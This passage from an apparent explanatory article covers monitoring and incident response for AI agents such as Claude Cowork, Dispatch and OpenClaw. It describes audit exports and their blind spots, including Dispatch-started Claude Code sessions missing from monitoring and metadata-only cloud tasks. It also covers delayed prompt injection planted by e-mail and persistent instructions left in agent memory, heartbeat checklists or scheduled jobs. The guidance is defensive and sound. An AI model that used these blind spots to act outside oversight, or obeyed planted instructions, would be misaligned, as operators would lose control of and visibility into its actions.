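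An operator can't remove all the sensitive content from the log without losing evidence, but she can limit the damage by keeping the log under a separate account, encrypting it, and deleting old entries after a set time. That time has to be long enough to cover delayed attacks. If an instruction planted in October takes effect in December, a log that goes back 30 days no longer contains the e-mail that carried it.

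### What companies can now see

Pluto Security reported that, according to documentation in March 2026, Cowork activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API or data exports. By autumn, companies had both tools in the table.

Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes an export of Cowork events for Team and Enterprise plans. An identifier links every event that follows from one prompt, so an investigator can list everything Claude did in response. The events show whether the user approved or rejected an action or whether Cowork decided it under existing permissions. When the automatic reviewer is on, they can also include its verdict. A security team can build alerts on these events. Niemi, who writes for the software company Elastic, describes how Elastic's security team monitors Claude Code and Cowork.

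By default, current versions of the app leave the text of prompts, Claude's responses and the details of tool calls out of the export. This protects employees, but it limits what an investigator can learn about a planted instruction. A company can include more content for sessions that start on the desktop, but scheduled tasks in the cloud always send only metadata, even though nobody is watching when they run. The export always includes user e-mail addresses and the paths of connected folders, so a folder's name can reveal something private even when its contents are left out.

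According to Anthropic, the Cowork export includes Cowork tasks that Dispatch starts, but not Claude Code sessions that it starts. An order sent from the phone could therefore lead to work that doesn't appear in the company's monitoring if the parent agent starts a Claude Code session instead of a Cowork task.

The Compliance API returns much more content and raises larger privacy questions. Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions for six years unless the company has set a different period, and doesn't mask passwords or personal data in them. Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default limit, but the API can't return them after the session is deleted. Each run of a scheduled task appears as a separate session without the task's name, so an investigator looking for the run that sent the wrong spreadsheet has to search by time and content.

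Neither tool helps an ordinary subscriber. The Compliance API requires an Enterprise plan and the export requires a Team or Enterprise plan, but Anthropic lists Dispatch only for individual plans. The typical Dispatch user can check the conversation, the sessions in the app, and whatever files the current version leaves on her computer.

### After a suspected break-in

OpenClaw gives operators a sequence of steps for a suspected compromise of the Gateway or a connected chat account.

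1. **Contain.** The operator stops the Gateway and restricts it to the loopback address. She then disables risky private chats, requires a mention of the agent in groups, and removes any rule that admits everyone.
2. **Rotate credentials.** She replaces the Gateway's token or password, the copies on other computers that connect to it, the credentials for chat services, and the keys for the model provider.
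3. **Audit.** She reads the Gateway's logs and the session transcripts, looks for recent settings that could have widened access, and runs OpenClaw's security audit again.
4. **Collect evidence.** She notes the time, the operating system and the OpenClaw version. She keeps the transcripts and a short extract from the log, removes secrets from them, and records what the attacker sent, what the agent did, and whether other computers could reach the Gateway.

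A new credential doesn't always take effect immediately. A new Gateway token applies at once only if the login method stays the same. If the operator changes the method, or if the Gateway received its password from the system at startup, she has to restart the Gateway.

Containing the damage first is sensible, but the operator should copy the log before she restarts the computer. OpenClaw saves its log in a temporary folder by default, and many systems empty that folder on restart. The transcripts are in a different folder and should survive, although an intruder who controlled the computer could have changed them. She can compare them with the message history in her chat app.

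OpenClaw's audit list covers network settings, logins, chat policies, tool privileges and plugins, but not the agent's memory, heartbeat checklist or scheduled jobs. An attacker can leave instructions in any of these last three places, and issuing a new token doesn't remove them. The operator should read all three before restarting the agent, or the Gateway may carry out the attacker's instructions at the next heartbeat.

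She can do only part of this from the train. She can use her phone to revoke the chat and model credentials on the services' websites, and she can ask someone at home to shut down the computer. The rest has to wait unless she has a separate login to the host. If the spreadsheet has already gone to a stranger, the most urgent remaining step is to warn her suppliers that someone else has their bank details, which she can do without access to the host.
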